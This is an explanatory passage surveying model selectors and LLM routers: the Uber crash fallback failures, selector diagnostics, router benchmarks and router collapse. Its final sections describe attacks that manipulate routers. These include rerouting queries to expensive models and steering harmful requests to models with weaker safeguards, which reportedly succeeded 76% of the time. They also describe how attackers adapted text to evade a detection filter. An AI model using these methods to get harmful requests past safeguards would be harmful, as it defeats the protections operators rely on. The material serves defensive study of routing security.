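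Uber had also disabled another fallback, the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the results suggest that hard braking could have made a large difference even that late, partly because slowing the car gave the woman more time to walk clear.

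### The causes that investigators identified

Uber's system resembled a learned selector in that an early choice between categories determined the prediction, and a wrong choice affected everything that followed. However, the NTSB does not call it a learned selector. The agency describes labels that set goals within one path-prediction process, and does not say that each label had its own trained predictor. A single crash also can't show how often such a design fails, or how it compares with one that does not use labels.

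The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributes all three to a poor safety culture. It also cites the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The findings treat the system's failure to label the pedestrian correctly or predict her path as a limitation whose risks Uber did not adequately manage, rather than as the main cause.

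Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use the crash as an example in a study of how responsibility is divided in such systems. They warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", someone blamed for an automated system's decisions. The operator in Tempe broke a clear rule against using a phone, but Uber had also given her a task that people do badly, with no second person to help and no warning until it was too late.

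### The revised system and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. The revised system keeps an object's previous positions when its label changes and uses them to predict its path. It can also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Without this second change, the previous positions might not have outweighed a wrong goal.

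Uber also changed the fallback. It removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s² per second on how quickly braking could increase, and kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking active. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed suppression, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash.

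At the investigators' request, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018 to assess how the changes would have affected the crash. The new software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when the car was about 88 m away. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

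The replay can't show how much keeping the tracking history helped, because the new software had changes beyond those to prediction and braking, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation. The new software also labelled the woman correctly so early that the replay may not have tested what the system does when a label keeps changing. Uber could have tested this by running the old labels through the new path prediction with and without the tracking history.

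## Diagnosing a selector that could not beat the best of five models

In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, LeDuc and Trask try to separate the possible causes of a failure, which Uber's replay could not do. They trained selectors to choose among five models that predict which students will drop out of an online course, but the selectors did no better than the best of the five. This task is not safety-critical, since a wrong prediction might only lead a tutor to contact the wrong student, but the method of diagnosis also applies to selectors that control something dangerous.

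### Five models and three ways to learn the choice

The data come from 52 offerings of an introductory computer science course on edX, an online learning platform. In the main test, each model uses 14 days of a student's activity to predict whether the student will be inactive for the next 14 days. About a third of the students were inactive for that period. One model is a logistic regression, three are built from decision trees, and the fifth combines the predictions of other models. All five use the same 28 measures of activity, such as the number of active days, and a marker for whether the course was online or in person.

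The selector receives those inputs too, along with the five predicted probabilities and a few figures calculated from them. For each student in the training data, the researchers labelled as the winner the model that had given the highest probability to what the student actually did. They trained selectors in three ways. Behavioural cloning teaches a network to reproduce the winner labels. DQN, a reinforcement-learning method, estimates the reward for choosing each model. CQL is DQN with an added penalty that keeps its choices closer to those in the training data.

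| Method | Picks the winner | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | 76.2% |
| CQL, most accurate setting | 49.7% | 75.3% |
| Behavioural cloning | 50.8% | 75.2% |
| DQN | 35.6% | 74.3% |
| Oracle | 100% | 82.5% |

The researchers repeated the test with 16 combinations of observation and prediction periods, each between 7 and 28 days. The oracle beat the best single model by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Behavioural cloning did worse than the best single model in all 16 combinations, by an average of 1.6 points. The paper gives results for DQN and CQL only in the main test, where both also did worse than the best single model.

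### Identical cases with different winners

The researchers blame local ambiguity, meaning that the best model can differ between cases that look alike to the selector. Suppose two students were active on the same six days, watched the same videos and last logged in three days ago. Model A predicts that both will stay, and model B predicts that both will drop out. One student has lost interest and never returns, so B is right. The other is on holiday and logs in again the next week, so A is right. The selector sees identical inputs for both students, so it has to choose the same model for both and gets one of them wrong.

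Suppose that 100 students look like this and 60 of them stay. The best a selector can do is always choose A, which is right 60 times. More data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split. To do better, the selector needs an input that separates the two groups, such as a record of planned absences.

The dropout selectors were especially likely to face this problem. When the outcome is yes or no and the models disagree, choosing a model amounts to predicting the outcome. The five models already predicted it from the same activity measures the selectors used, and the selectors' other inputs were all calculated from those measures. A selector could therefore beat the best model only by making better use of the same information.

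### The three stages

The researchers first estimated how well any selector could do with the available inputs. For each student in the training data, they found the ten students with the most similar inputs and checked how many had the same winning model. On average, 38.8% did. Pairing students at random would give about 24%, so the inputs carry some information about which model wins, but students with similar inputs still usually have different winning models.

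A selector can score higher than this percentage. In the example, two students picked at random have the same winner only 52% of the time, yet a selector can be right for 60% of students. The researchers therefore also built a simple selector that finds the ten most similar training students and uses their winners to choose a model for each new student. It picked the winner 48.6% of the time, and 74.7% of its predictions were correct. This result is only a rough ceiling, since behavioural cloning picked the winner slightly more often.

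In the second stage, the researchers compared the learning methods with that estimate. If one had come close to it and the others had fallen far short, better training might have helped. DQN picked the winner much less often than CQL and behavioural cloning did, but its predictions were only about one point less accurate. CQL picked the winner about as often as behavioural cloning and was no more accurate. An earlier version of DQN never chose the logistic regression because its reward for doing so was always zero. It picked the winner 15.8% of the time, less often than random choice would, but 74.9% of its predictions were correct. The winner label is a poor target partly because at least two models were right for 77.8% of students, so the label often depends on a tiny difference in probability.

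The third stage tests whether changing the inputs raises the limit on accuracy. Behavioural cloning was right for 74.8% of students with only the five models' probabilities and 75.2% with all the inputs. Adding 13 measures of disagreement among the models gave 74.7%. On average over the 16 combinations, these measures helped the selector pick the winner 3.0 percentage points more often but lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points.

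However, the researchers calculated all 13 measures from the same five probabilities, so the experiment shows only that rearranging existing information did not help. Their advice to change the inputs or collect new data is a reasonable inference, but they have not yet tested new information, such as grades or messages to tutors.

### Which explanations the evidence rules out

A shortage of training data does not explain the result. When the researchers increased the training set from 800 to 8,000 students and tested on 2,000 others, behavioural cloning improved from 74.0% to 75.3%, and the best single model improved from 73.9% to 75.3%. Similar students were no more likely than before to have the same best model.

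The failure also looks milder in this larger test. The "best single model" is the one that was most accurate on the test students, which nobody could have known in advance. Behavioural cloning matched it, and beat the model with the highest training accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. The second comparison is weak, because a model can achieve high training accuracy by memorising its data, and a developer using cross-validation might have picked a better one. The lead is also only 12 to 22 students out of 2,000, and Crosse and colleagues call it suggestive.

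Ties between models could have made the selectors look worse than they were, so the researchers also counted only the harmful choices, where the selector used a wrong model although another was right. Always using the best single model led to a harmful choice for 5.9% of students, compared with 8.9% for behavioural cloning and 10.1% for DQN. These figures don't quite match the reported accuracies, which imply 7.3% for behavioural cloning, but the single model did better by both measures.

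The evidence on distribution shift is less direct. The share of students for whom each model performed best differed by only 7% in total between the training and test data, but by 29% when the researchers compared small groups of similar students. They argue that shift should have hurt CQL more than DQN, because CQL stays closer to the training data, but it did not. The 29% may be mostly noise, since by a rough calculation two groups of ten students drawn from the same population would differ by about 30% through chance alone. Training and test students also came from one random sample, so the study doesn't test how the selector would perform in a different course.

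*Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty in selectors that choose a classifier by its accuracy on similar training cases. The selectors had trouble finding a good classifier even when the researchers built the pool so that at least one member classified each training case correctly. For each difficult case, the researchers trained new classifiers on the cases around it, which made a good classifier easier to find and improved accuracy. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model routers also tend to level off well below the oracle's performance.

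Some selectors improve accuracy despite ambiguity. *BridgeRouter* (2026) describes one that chooses among seven ways of processing recordings of brain activity. On one clinical dataset, the selector raised class-averaged accuracy from 69.9% to 81.4%, recovering 38% of the oracle gap. The 69.9% baseline was a single model chosen on validation data, as a developer would have to do.

### Choosing per case, per group or once for all

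Even if the inputs predict which model will do best, there may be too few examples to learn the relationship. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in controllers, which decide whether a model should answer a question directly, gather context first, pass the question to another model or abstain. A controller can use one action for every case, use one for each of a few groups, or choose separately for each case. With unlimited data, choosing per case is never worse than the simpler rules because it can reproduce them, but it can be worse when data is limited.

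The researchers derived a sample-size threshold for a simple per-case controller that answers directly unless the model's confidence is in the lowest fraction q of cases, when it uses a fallback. In their test on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the loss is 0.05 for a right answer, 1.55 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining. Abstaining therefore lowers the loss by 0.55 if the answer would have been wrong and raises it by 0.95 if it would have been right. The controller does better than break even only if more than 63% of the answers it withholds would have been wrong.

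To leading order, the number of examples needed to tell reliably whether the controller helps is

n = 2 × α × (1 − α) × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (q × β²)

Here α is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, β is how far α exceeds the break-even share, and δ is the accepted risk of mistaking harm for benefit or the reverse. Halving β quadruples the number of examples needed. On FOLIO, α was 0.687 and β was 0.053. With q at 0.3 and δ at 0.05, the controller needed about 1,900 examples, but the dataset has 203.

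The table gives the average loss for the best controller of each kind, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Examples | Examples needed | One action | One per group | Per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | – | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 |
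| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 23 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 |

On SMS-Spam, a different action would have been better for only 0.9% of messages, so there was almost nothing to gain. The group rule learned to use the same action everywhere, and the per-case controller did very slightly worse. On FOLIO, the group rule won because it only had to learn which action was best on average in each of six groups. But even a coarse rule can do badly with so little data. Forming the groups with a small decision tree instead raised the loss to 0.7981, which was worse than using one action throughout.

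Choosing per case won on the two image datasets, but only narrowly on A-OKVQA, where the decision-tree groups did even better, with a loss of 0.3742. The agreement between theory and results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers calculated the thresholds from the test results and only one dataset fell below its threshold.

A more basic problem is that the formula uses α, a measure of how well confidence ranks all the answers, in place of the share of withheld answers that are wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not the same. The substitution fails on A-OKVQA, where the model gets 17% of the questions wrong. Even with perfect confidence scores, at most 56% of the lowest-scoring 30% of answers could be wrong, which is below the 63% needed to break even. The winning controller had more actions to choose from and did reduce the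 loss, but the figure of 45 examples is unreliable. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the share of withheld answers that are wrong and using it in place of α.

Extra examples don't help if the necessary information is missing. A separate test used 5,000 questions about text in photographs. A per-case controller that did not receive the text detected in each image had a loss of 0.8595, worse than the 0.8463 from always copying an answer from that text. A controller that also received the confidence of the copied answer reduced the loss to 0.8212. The dropout study recommends this kind of change to the inputs but did not test it.

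### A check before deployment

Together, the two studies suggest an order of work in which the cheapest tests come first.

1. Choose the best single model by cross-validation, then measure the oracle gap on other cases. If the members' answers vary from run to run, collect several answers per case, because chance can distort a gap measured from single answers, as it did in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*. If the gap is too small to justify a second model, keep the single one.

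2. Build a selector that copies the winner among similar past cases, and compare its errors with those of the single model. In the dropout study, this simple selector was right for 74.7% of students and the best model for 76.2%, an early sign that larger selectors would struggle. Irrelevant inputs can spoil the search for similar cases, so it is worth trying several measures of similarity. If none helps, look for new inputs or different members before training anything more elaborate.

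3. Try a rule with one choice for each of a few groups. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) suggests that much of the benefit of language-model routers may come from broad distinctions such as mathematics versus code. Keep the group rule only if it beats the single model on new cases.

4. Work out the break-even share from the costs of right and wrong switches, then estimate how many examples a per-case selector needs. If there are too few, use the group rule if it passed its test and the single model otherwise. Cross-validation alone may not settle this. On FOLIO, letting it choose among all the controllers reduced the loss by only 0.003, compared with 0.033 for the best group rule.

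5. Train at least two different kinds of selector. If one is clearly worse, its training may be at fault. If they all stop at about the same accuracy, return to the inputs.

6. Compare the finished selector with the single model on cases that played no part in the earlier steps, and deploy it only if the whole confidence interval for the improvement is above zero. If the selector changes whether the answer is right in 10% of cases, a test on 2,000 cases has a margin of about 1.4 points either way, so a measured gain of one point is not enough.

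In a safety-critical system, the last comparison should weight errors by severity instead of counting them, and a guaranteed limit on misrouting requires further statistical methods. Developers also need to repeat the check whenever the members or the population change. The dropout results come from a single course, and the researchers excluded about 85% of enrolled learners for having too little activity, so even on edX the best choice could be different for the excluded learners.

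## Language-model routers measured against simple baselines

The dropout selectors only had to be right more often than the best of their five models. Most language-model routers also have to save money. A chatbot company, for example, can send easy questions to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Such a router can be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate than the best single model, so comparing it only with that model does not show whether it chooses well.

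### Predicted quality minus a cost penalty

Many routers estimate, for each model, the chance that it will answer a question correctly and the price of its answer. They then choose the model with the highest

score = predicted chance of a correct answer − λ × predicted cost

The cost penalty λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save a dollar. Each model's score is its chance of answering correctly minus λ times its cost in dollars. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly for $0.001, and an expensive one has a 90% chance for $0.05. If λ is 2, the scores are 0.698 and 0.80, so the router picks the expensive model. If λ is 5, they are 0.695 and 0.65, so it picks the cheap one. If λ is 0, cost does not affect the choice.

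With accurate estimates, no other rule gets a higher expected accuracy for the same average spending. But a router with useless estimates can still appear to perform well. Suppose the cheap model is right on 70% of all questions and the expensive one on 90%. A router that sends half of the questions to each and scores 80% at about half the price does no better than choosing between the models by coin toss.

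A fair baseline for a router is to choose between two models at random for each query, in proportions that match the router's average cost. The baseline's expected accuracy and cost are weighted averages of the two models' figures, so changing the proportions traces a straight line between the models on a plot of accuracy against cost. A router chooses better than this random baseline only if its accuracy is above that line.

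### Six commercial routers against a random choice

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a baseline that chose at random between two models. The two were Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 models they tested, mixed in whatever proportion matched the router's cost. They used 800 questions from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. For each question they recorded which model the router chose, then ran that model themselves, so that the same prices and grading applied to every router.

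| Router | Settings tested | Best setting, compared with the random mix | Worst setting, compared with the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 points | – |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 points | −1.8 points |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 points | −8.8 points |
| Azure Model Router | 2 | −2.2 points | −8.4 points |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 points | −8.8 points |
| OrcaRouter | 1 | −10.5 points | – |

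None of the 14 settings beat the random mix, and 13 did significantly worse. The exception was the vLLM router, which the researchers had fitted to their own training questions. Only OrcaRouter fell more than 10 points short of the random mix.

Using only the cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, would have been hard to beat. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the model answered about 81% of the questions correctly at about $6 per 1,000. The commercial routers scored between 71.0% and 81.1% and cost between $10 and $120 per 1,000.

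The comparison puts the routers at some disadvantage. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only 12 days before the test, and some routers did not offer it yet. For those routers, Wang and colleagues also tried a random mix of two GPT-5.6 models from July. With baselines matched this way, five of the 14 settings came within the margin of error, and the other nine were still worse. Some of the routers were also built for different purposes. OpenRouter's picks the models that its users have called most often for similar tasks over the past week, and vLLM's has no mechanism for saving money. Benchmark questions may not resemble what customers ask, and the researchers collected only one answer per model to each question.

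The researchers work for Fastino Labs, an AI company, and tested other companies' products, but they report equally disappointing results for a router of their own.

### Why the hardest questions bring little gain

Wang and colleagues describe four patterns in the routers' choices:

- Difficulty blindness: the routers hardly took difficulty into account. Among pairs of questions that differed in difficulty and went to models of different strength, the harder question went to the stronger model at most 59% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%.
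- Length reversal: questions that need long answers tend to be harder, but five settings tended to send them to cheaper models.
- Semantic matching: most routers sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model, although some were much harder than others.
- Roster suboptimality: most routers chose among many models that were poor value. OrcaRouter used 96 different ones.

The usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy and cost, partly explains why they neglect the hardest questions. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for intelligence and attainment tests, gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d:

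chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The gain from escalation, meaning from sending a question to the strong model instead of the weak one, is the difference between their two chances. For a strong model with an ability of 2 and a weak one with an ability of 0, the formula gives:

| Difficulty | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from escalation |
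|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

The gain peaks halfway between the two abilities. As questions get harder, each model's chance falls fastest when it is near 50%, and more slowly the further it is from 50% in either direction. On fairly easy questions the weak model is closer to 50%, so its chance falls faster and the gain grows. On hard ones the strong model is closer, so the gain shrinks. The turning point is where both chances fall at the same rate, which happens when difficulty is equally far from both abilities:

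d = (θ of the strong model + θ of the weak model) ÷ 2

The test results fit this account. Wang and colleagues ranked the questions by difficulty and escalated a fifth of them. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they escalated the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when they escalated the hardest fifth.

Length reversal has a similar cause. A correct short answer counts as much as a correct long one but costs less, so a router can improve its score by using the expensive model where answers are short. Sending the fifth of questions with the shortest answers to the expensive model gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than sending the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the cost.

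Neither argument explains why the routers did worse than a random mix. A router that was good at finding moderately hard questions, or at getting correct answers at low cost, would have beaten it. Wang and colleagues mostly blame the choice of models. Even with perfect information about each question's difficulty, the best router with two models came within 1 point of the best router with any number of models.

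Their own router predicted how difficult each question was from another language model's internal activity, and used that prediction to choose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. It avoided all four patterns, but scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the random mix on types of question absent from its training. Even a router that knew the true difficulty scored within 0.2 points of the random mix. The two models' accuracies differed by only 1.6 points overall, so there was little to gain from choosing between them.

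Routing by difficulty did not work better when the models differed more. With a much weaker model in place of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a router that was given each question's true difficulty and sent the hardest ones to the stronger model first did 1.9 to 6.4 points worse than the random mix. It used its budget on long answers to questions that both models often got wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue that users would still want the stronger model to attempt questions that both models will probably get wrong, and propose a scoring method that rewards routers for escalating them. They acknowledge that this is a judgement and treat it as optional. In a safety-critical system, it may be better to abstain on such questions.

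In their survey, Moslem and Kelleher are more optimistic, concluding that well-designed routing can outperform the strongest single model by using models' different specialities. This depends on the models having such specialities. When Wang and colleagues tested 26 models, accounting for specialities barely improved predictions of which model would answer a question correctly. In an older collection of models, from around 2024, routing by type of question did better than routing by difficulty.

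### Predicting which model will answer a question correctly

A router that aims only for accuracy can ignore cost, but it still has to predict which models will answer a given question correctly. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that most reached nearly the same accuracy, which they call the routing plateau. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, while the best router was 10 to 30 points below the oracle on every benchmark. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was consistently among the best.

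Two of the leading routers could reach the plateau while picking different models for as many as 70% of the questions. Their accuracy was still almost the same because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two.

Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the difficulty of predicting correctness for a single question. They analysed how 12 routers handled hard questions, defined as those that no more than about 30% of the models answered correctly. These questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall from the oracle. Some of this is unavoidable, since a choice is more likely to be wrong when few models are right. But the routers hardly changed their behaviour on these questions and kept favouring the models with the best overall record, although the models that were right varied much more.

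More training helped only a little. The researchers built a set of about 300,000 questions with graded answers from nine models, 13 times as many as in their main comparison. They used all of it, switched to a larger network to read the questions, and trained that network further. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points on average, but left them 13.3 points below the oracle. The method that looks up similar questions matched their average without the further training.

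Random variation in the models' answers does not seem to explain the gap here, although it did for the five copies of one model described earlier. When Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each model and counted the model as correct only if most of them were correct, the oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. They suggest giving routers more information than the question alone, such as the beginning of each model's answer. The three-stage diagnosis of the dropout selectors also supported adding new inputs.

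### Unfamiliar questions

In those tests, the routers were trained and tested on similar questions. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on types of question absent from their training. They used two public collections of recorded answers, RouterBench and SPROUT, each of which combines several benchmarks. They trained the routers on all but one benchmark, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each benchmark. When cost was not counted, no router beat the single model that had done best on the training questions.

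The paper attributes this to the fact that models' results on similar questions can be misleading. Many routers represent each question by its meaning, so questions on related topics lie close together. When the training data included the question's own benchmark, more than 95% of the question's 100 nearest neighbours came from that benchmark, and results on them predicted performance well. Without it, about 80% of the neighbours came from a single other benchmark, usually one with a similar topic or style but rarely the one whose results best predicted how the models would perform.

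The researchers then represented each question by the internal state of a language model that had read it. This improved the results when the score included a penalty for cost. The table shows accuracy minus this penalty, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Similar questions, judged by meaning | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Similar questions, judged by internal state | 0.701 | 0.773 |

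The improvement may have come partly from the new neighbours nearly always requiring the same form of answer, such as a choice from a list. Most of the gain came from better predictions of cost on RouterBench and from better predictions of accuracy on SPROUT. The newest models in both collections date from about 2024, so the size of the gains may not be the same for current models.

Under distribution shift, whether a router looks good can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers that try to pick the model least likely to respond harmfully to a dangerous request. Using recorded responses from 44 models to 393 requests, they tested each router on categories of request absent from its training.

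| Method | Share of requests with a harmful response |
|---|---|
| Safest single model in the training categories | 11.3% |
| Router | 8.2% |
| Safest single model in the test category, chosen with hindsight | 0% |

The router beats the model that an operator could have chosen in advance, but loses to the one chosen using the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina note that *LLMRouterBench* picks the best single model with hindsight, and that other studies rarely explain how they picked theirs. They found that hindsight makes little difference when training and test requests are alike, and much more when they are not. The fair comparison, with the model chosen in advance, does not show much routing skill either. When they repeated the test with many smaller groups of models, the router usually sent every request in the new category to the one model that the training results would have recommended.

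### Routers that collapse onto one model

A router has collapsed when it sends nearly everything to one model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, give an example with medical questions. They used four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, ranging from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. They labelled each of 12,000 everyday instructions with the smallest model whose answer a judge marked correct and complete. The judge was the second-largest of the four models, so it also graded its own answers. They then trained three routers to predict the label.

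The smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of the instructions. All three routers learned to choose it almost every time and matched the label in 79.3% to 79.4% of test cases. Replacing the inputs with random numbers gave the same result, so the routers had learned only which label was most common.

Label imbalance causes collapse because a standard classifier picks the most probable label. In this training data, the smallest model was the right label 19 times as often as the largest (79.3% against 4.2%). A classifier will pick the largest model over the smallest only if a question's features are at least 19 times as common among questions that need the largest as among those that need the smallest. Two of the routers relied on question length and punctuation, which are far less informative than that. A similar imbalance pushed the nuPlan classifiers towards always choosing GameFormer.

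Like the nuPlan selector's ranking loss, this training ignores how serious each mistake is. Choosing too small a model can produce a wrong answer, while choosing too large a model only wastes money. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as the wasted money, the break-even rule favours the larger model whenever there is more than a 10% chance that only the larger model will be right.

Garg and Sagtani then gave a collapsed router 10,000 medical exam questions from MedQA. It answered 39.2% correctly, compared with a ceiling of about 83.3%. One question asked which supplement to recommend for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The router chose the smallest model, which answered "rickets", a disease that the right supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

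Part of the 44-point gap depends on how the answers were graded. The largest model scored 83.3% when only the chosen letter counted. The 39.2% appears to come from the judge, because it is close to the 38.1% that the judge gave the smallest model. The table compares the smallest and largest models under each grading method.

| Grading on MedQA | Smallest model | Largest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
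| Chosen letter | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |
| Language model as judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |

The judge sometimes gave the larger models full marks for confident, well-organised medical explanations that ended in the wrong answer letter. A length limit also cut off 57% of the answers. The collapsed router nearly always used the smallest model, so its like-for-like loss was about 40 points when answers were scored by the chosen letter. The ceiling is only the largest model's score, and an oracle that picked the best model for each question could do better.

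The routers could have avoided most of this loss by sending every medical question to the second-largest model. That model chose the correct letter for 78.4% of questions and had a typical response time of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the smallest model and 10.6 for the largest. Garg and Sagtani recommend detecting the subject first and sending medical questions to this model by default.

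Giving the rarer labels more weight in training prevented the collapse, and the router used all four models. However, its accuracy averaged across the four labels was only 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. This result does not show that the router could tell which questions needed a larger model.

### Routers that fall out of date

A router's predictions apply to the models it trained on, and those change quickly. Wang and colleagues did not follow any router over time, but their comparison gives some idea of how much this matters. The two GPT-5.6 models in their older baseline came out on July 9, 2026, and Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on August 13. At the same cost, a random mix that included Gemini 3.7 Flash was 0.9 to 3.6 points more accurate than the older mix. A router that matched the best available mix in July would therefore have fallen behind by August, even if its own accuracy had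 not changed.

Routers can also keep using old models for too long. In the test, OrcaRouter sent 30 questions to models that were no longer available, and the routers together sent 182 to Mistral NeMo, which the researchers rank below every other model. The researchers left out Amazon's router because it offered only outdated models.

Adding a model is easier with some routers than with others. According to Moslem and Kelleher, EmbedLLM needs retraining for every addition. With ICL-Router, the operator only has to run the new model on a representative set of questions, and the router uses the results as a profile of the model's abilities. The operator would presumably also need a new profile whenever a provider changes a model but keeps its name.

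Retraining a router on records of its own decisions can make its choices worse. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a 2026 paper, warns of this feedback loop. The records show only how the chosen model performed, so if the router stops using a model that once performed badly, it collects no evidence that a later version is better. An operator can avoid this by sending a small random share of questions to every model, though this raises costs and lowers accuracy somewhat.

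### Attacks that change only the route

An attacker who can influence the selector can decide which model answers, even when every model works as its maker intended. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, studied attacks that make a router choose the expensive model. A customer who pays a low flat price could use such an attack to get the best model every time, and a hostile user could use it to run up the operator's bill.

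*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks in the other direction, which push requests toward the weaker model. Someone who intercepts other people's questions could send them to a weak model, which would lower the quality of the answers. A user with a harmful request could steer it to a model with weaker safeguards, as users have reportedly done with ChatGPT's router. In the paper's pair of models, 250 harmful prompts apparently succeeded 76% of the time against the weaker model and 10% against the stronger one.

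Shafran and colleagues first attacked four open routers whose workings they knew. In most tests, the attacks moved nearly all of the questions meant for the cheap model to the expensive one, and the answers were generally no worse. They then tried attacks developed on one router against the other three. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, these attacks moved between 16% and 82% of the questions, depending on the pair of routers.

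The attacks also transferred to commercial services, to varying degrees:

| Service | Effect of attacks developed on open routers |
|---|---|
| Unify | 79% to 91% of the cheap model's questions moved, and costs rose about 1.7-fold |
| Not Diamond | 15% to 21% of the cheap model's questions moved |
| OpenRouter | 9 of 40 attacks moved every question, raising costs more than eightfold, and the rest had no effect |

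These tests date from late 2024, and the services have probably changed since. But in 2026 Zhang and colleagues studied the same four open routers and again found them highly vulnerable, especially to attacks that raise costs.

Simple defences have not worked well. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that flags unnatural-looking text. At one setting, it caught 97% of altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. After they changed the attack to produce more natural text, the filter caught none at the same setting, and the attack still rerouted most questions in nearly every test. Having another language model check or rephrase every question might work better, but could cost as much as the router saves. An operator could also look for users whose questions reach the expensive model unusually often, but an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

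Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that identified more than 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary questions. The earlier filter also looked strong until attackers adapted to it, so the more important test is against attacks designed to evade the detector. If one question in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% means about 25 false alarms for every real attack. This may be acceptable if flagged questions go to the best-protected model, but attackers trying to reach the expensive model would then succeed by being flagged.

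Another approach is to limit what the user can influence. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends routing on information that the operator controls, such as the type of task, the customer's account level and a fixed list of cases that must go to a particular model. A router that ignores the user's text is much harder to manipulate, but it loses its main evidence about which questions are difficult. That loss may be small, since routers make little use of difficulty. The paper also warns that an attacker could distort a router that retrains on its own traffic by sending misleading questions over a long period.

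*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) reports that trained neural routers are easier to attack than routers that only compare a question with past ones. Shafran and colleagues still diverted at least 90% of the cheap model's questions away from it on a comparison-based router, so comparison is not a reliable defence. *Securing Agentic AI* also recommends recording every routing decision, since a sudden shift towards expensive or weaker models could reveal an attack. Current monitoring tools do not track such shifts.

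Even a router that nobody can manipulate may choose too early to prevent harm, because an AI agent can encounter malicious instructions in a web page or file that it opens after the router has picked a model. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that on AgentDojo, a test of such attacks, a perfect router choosing before the agent starts work could reduce the rate of harm by at most two percentage points. Any further reduction has to come from the chosen model or from checks on what the agent does.

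## ChatGPT's automatic model switcher

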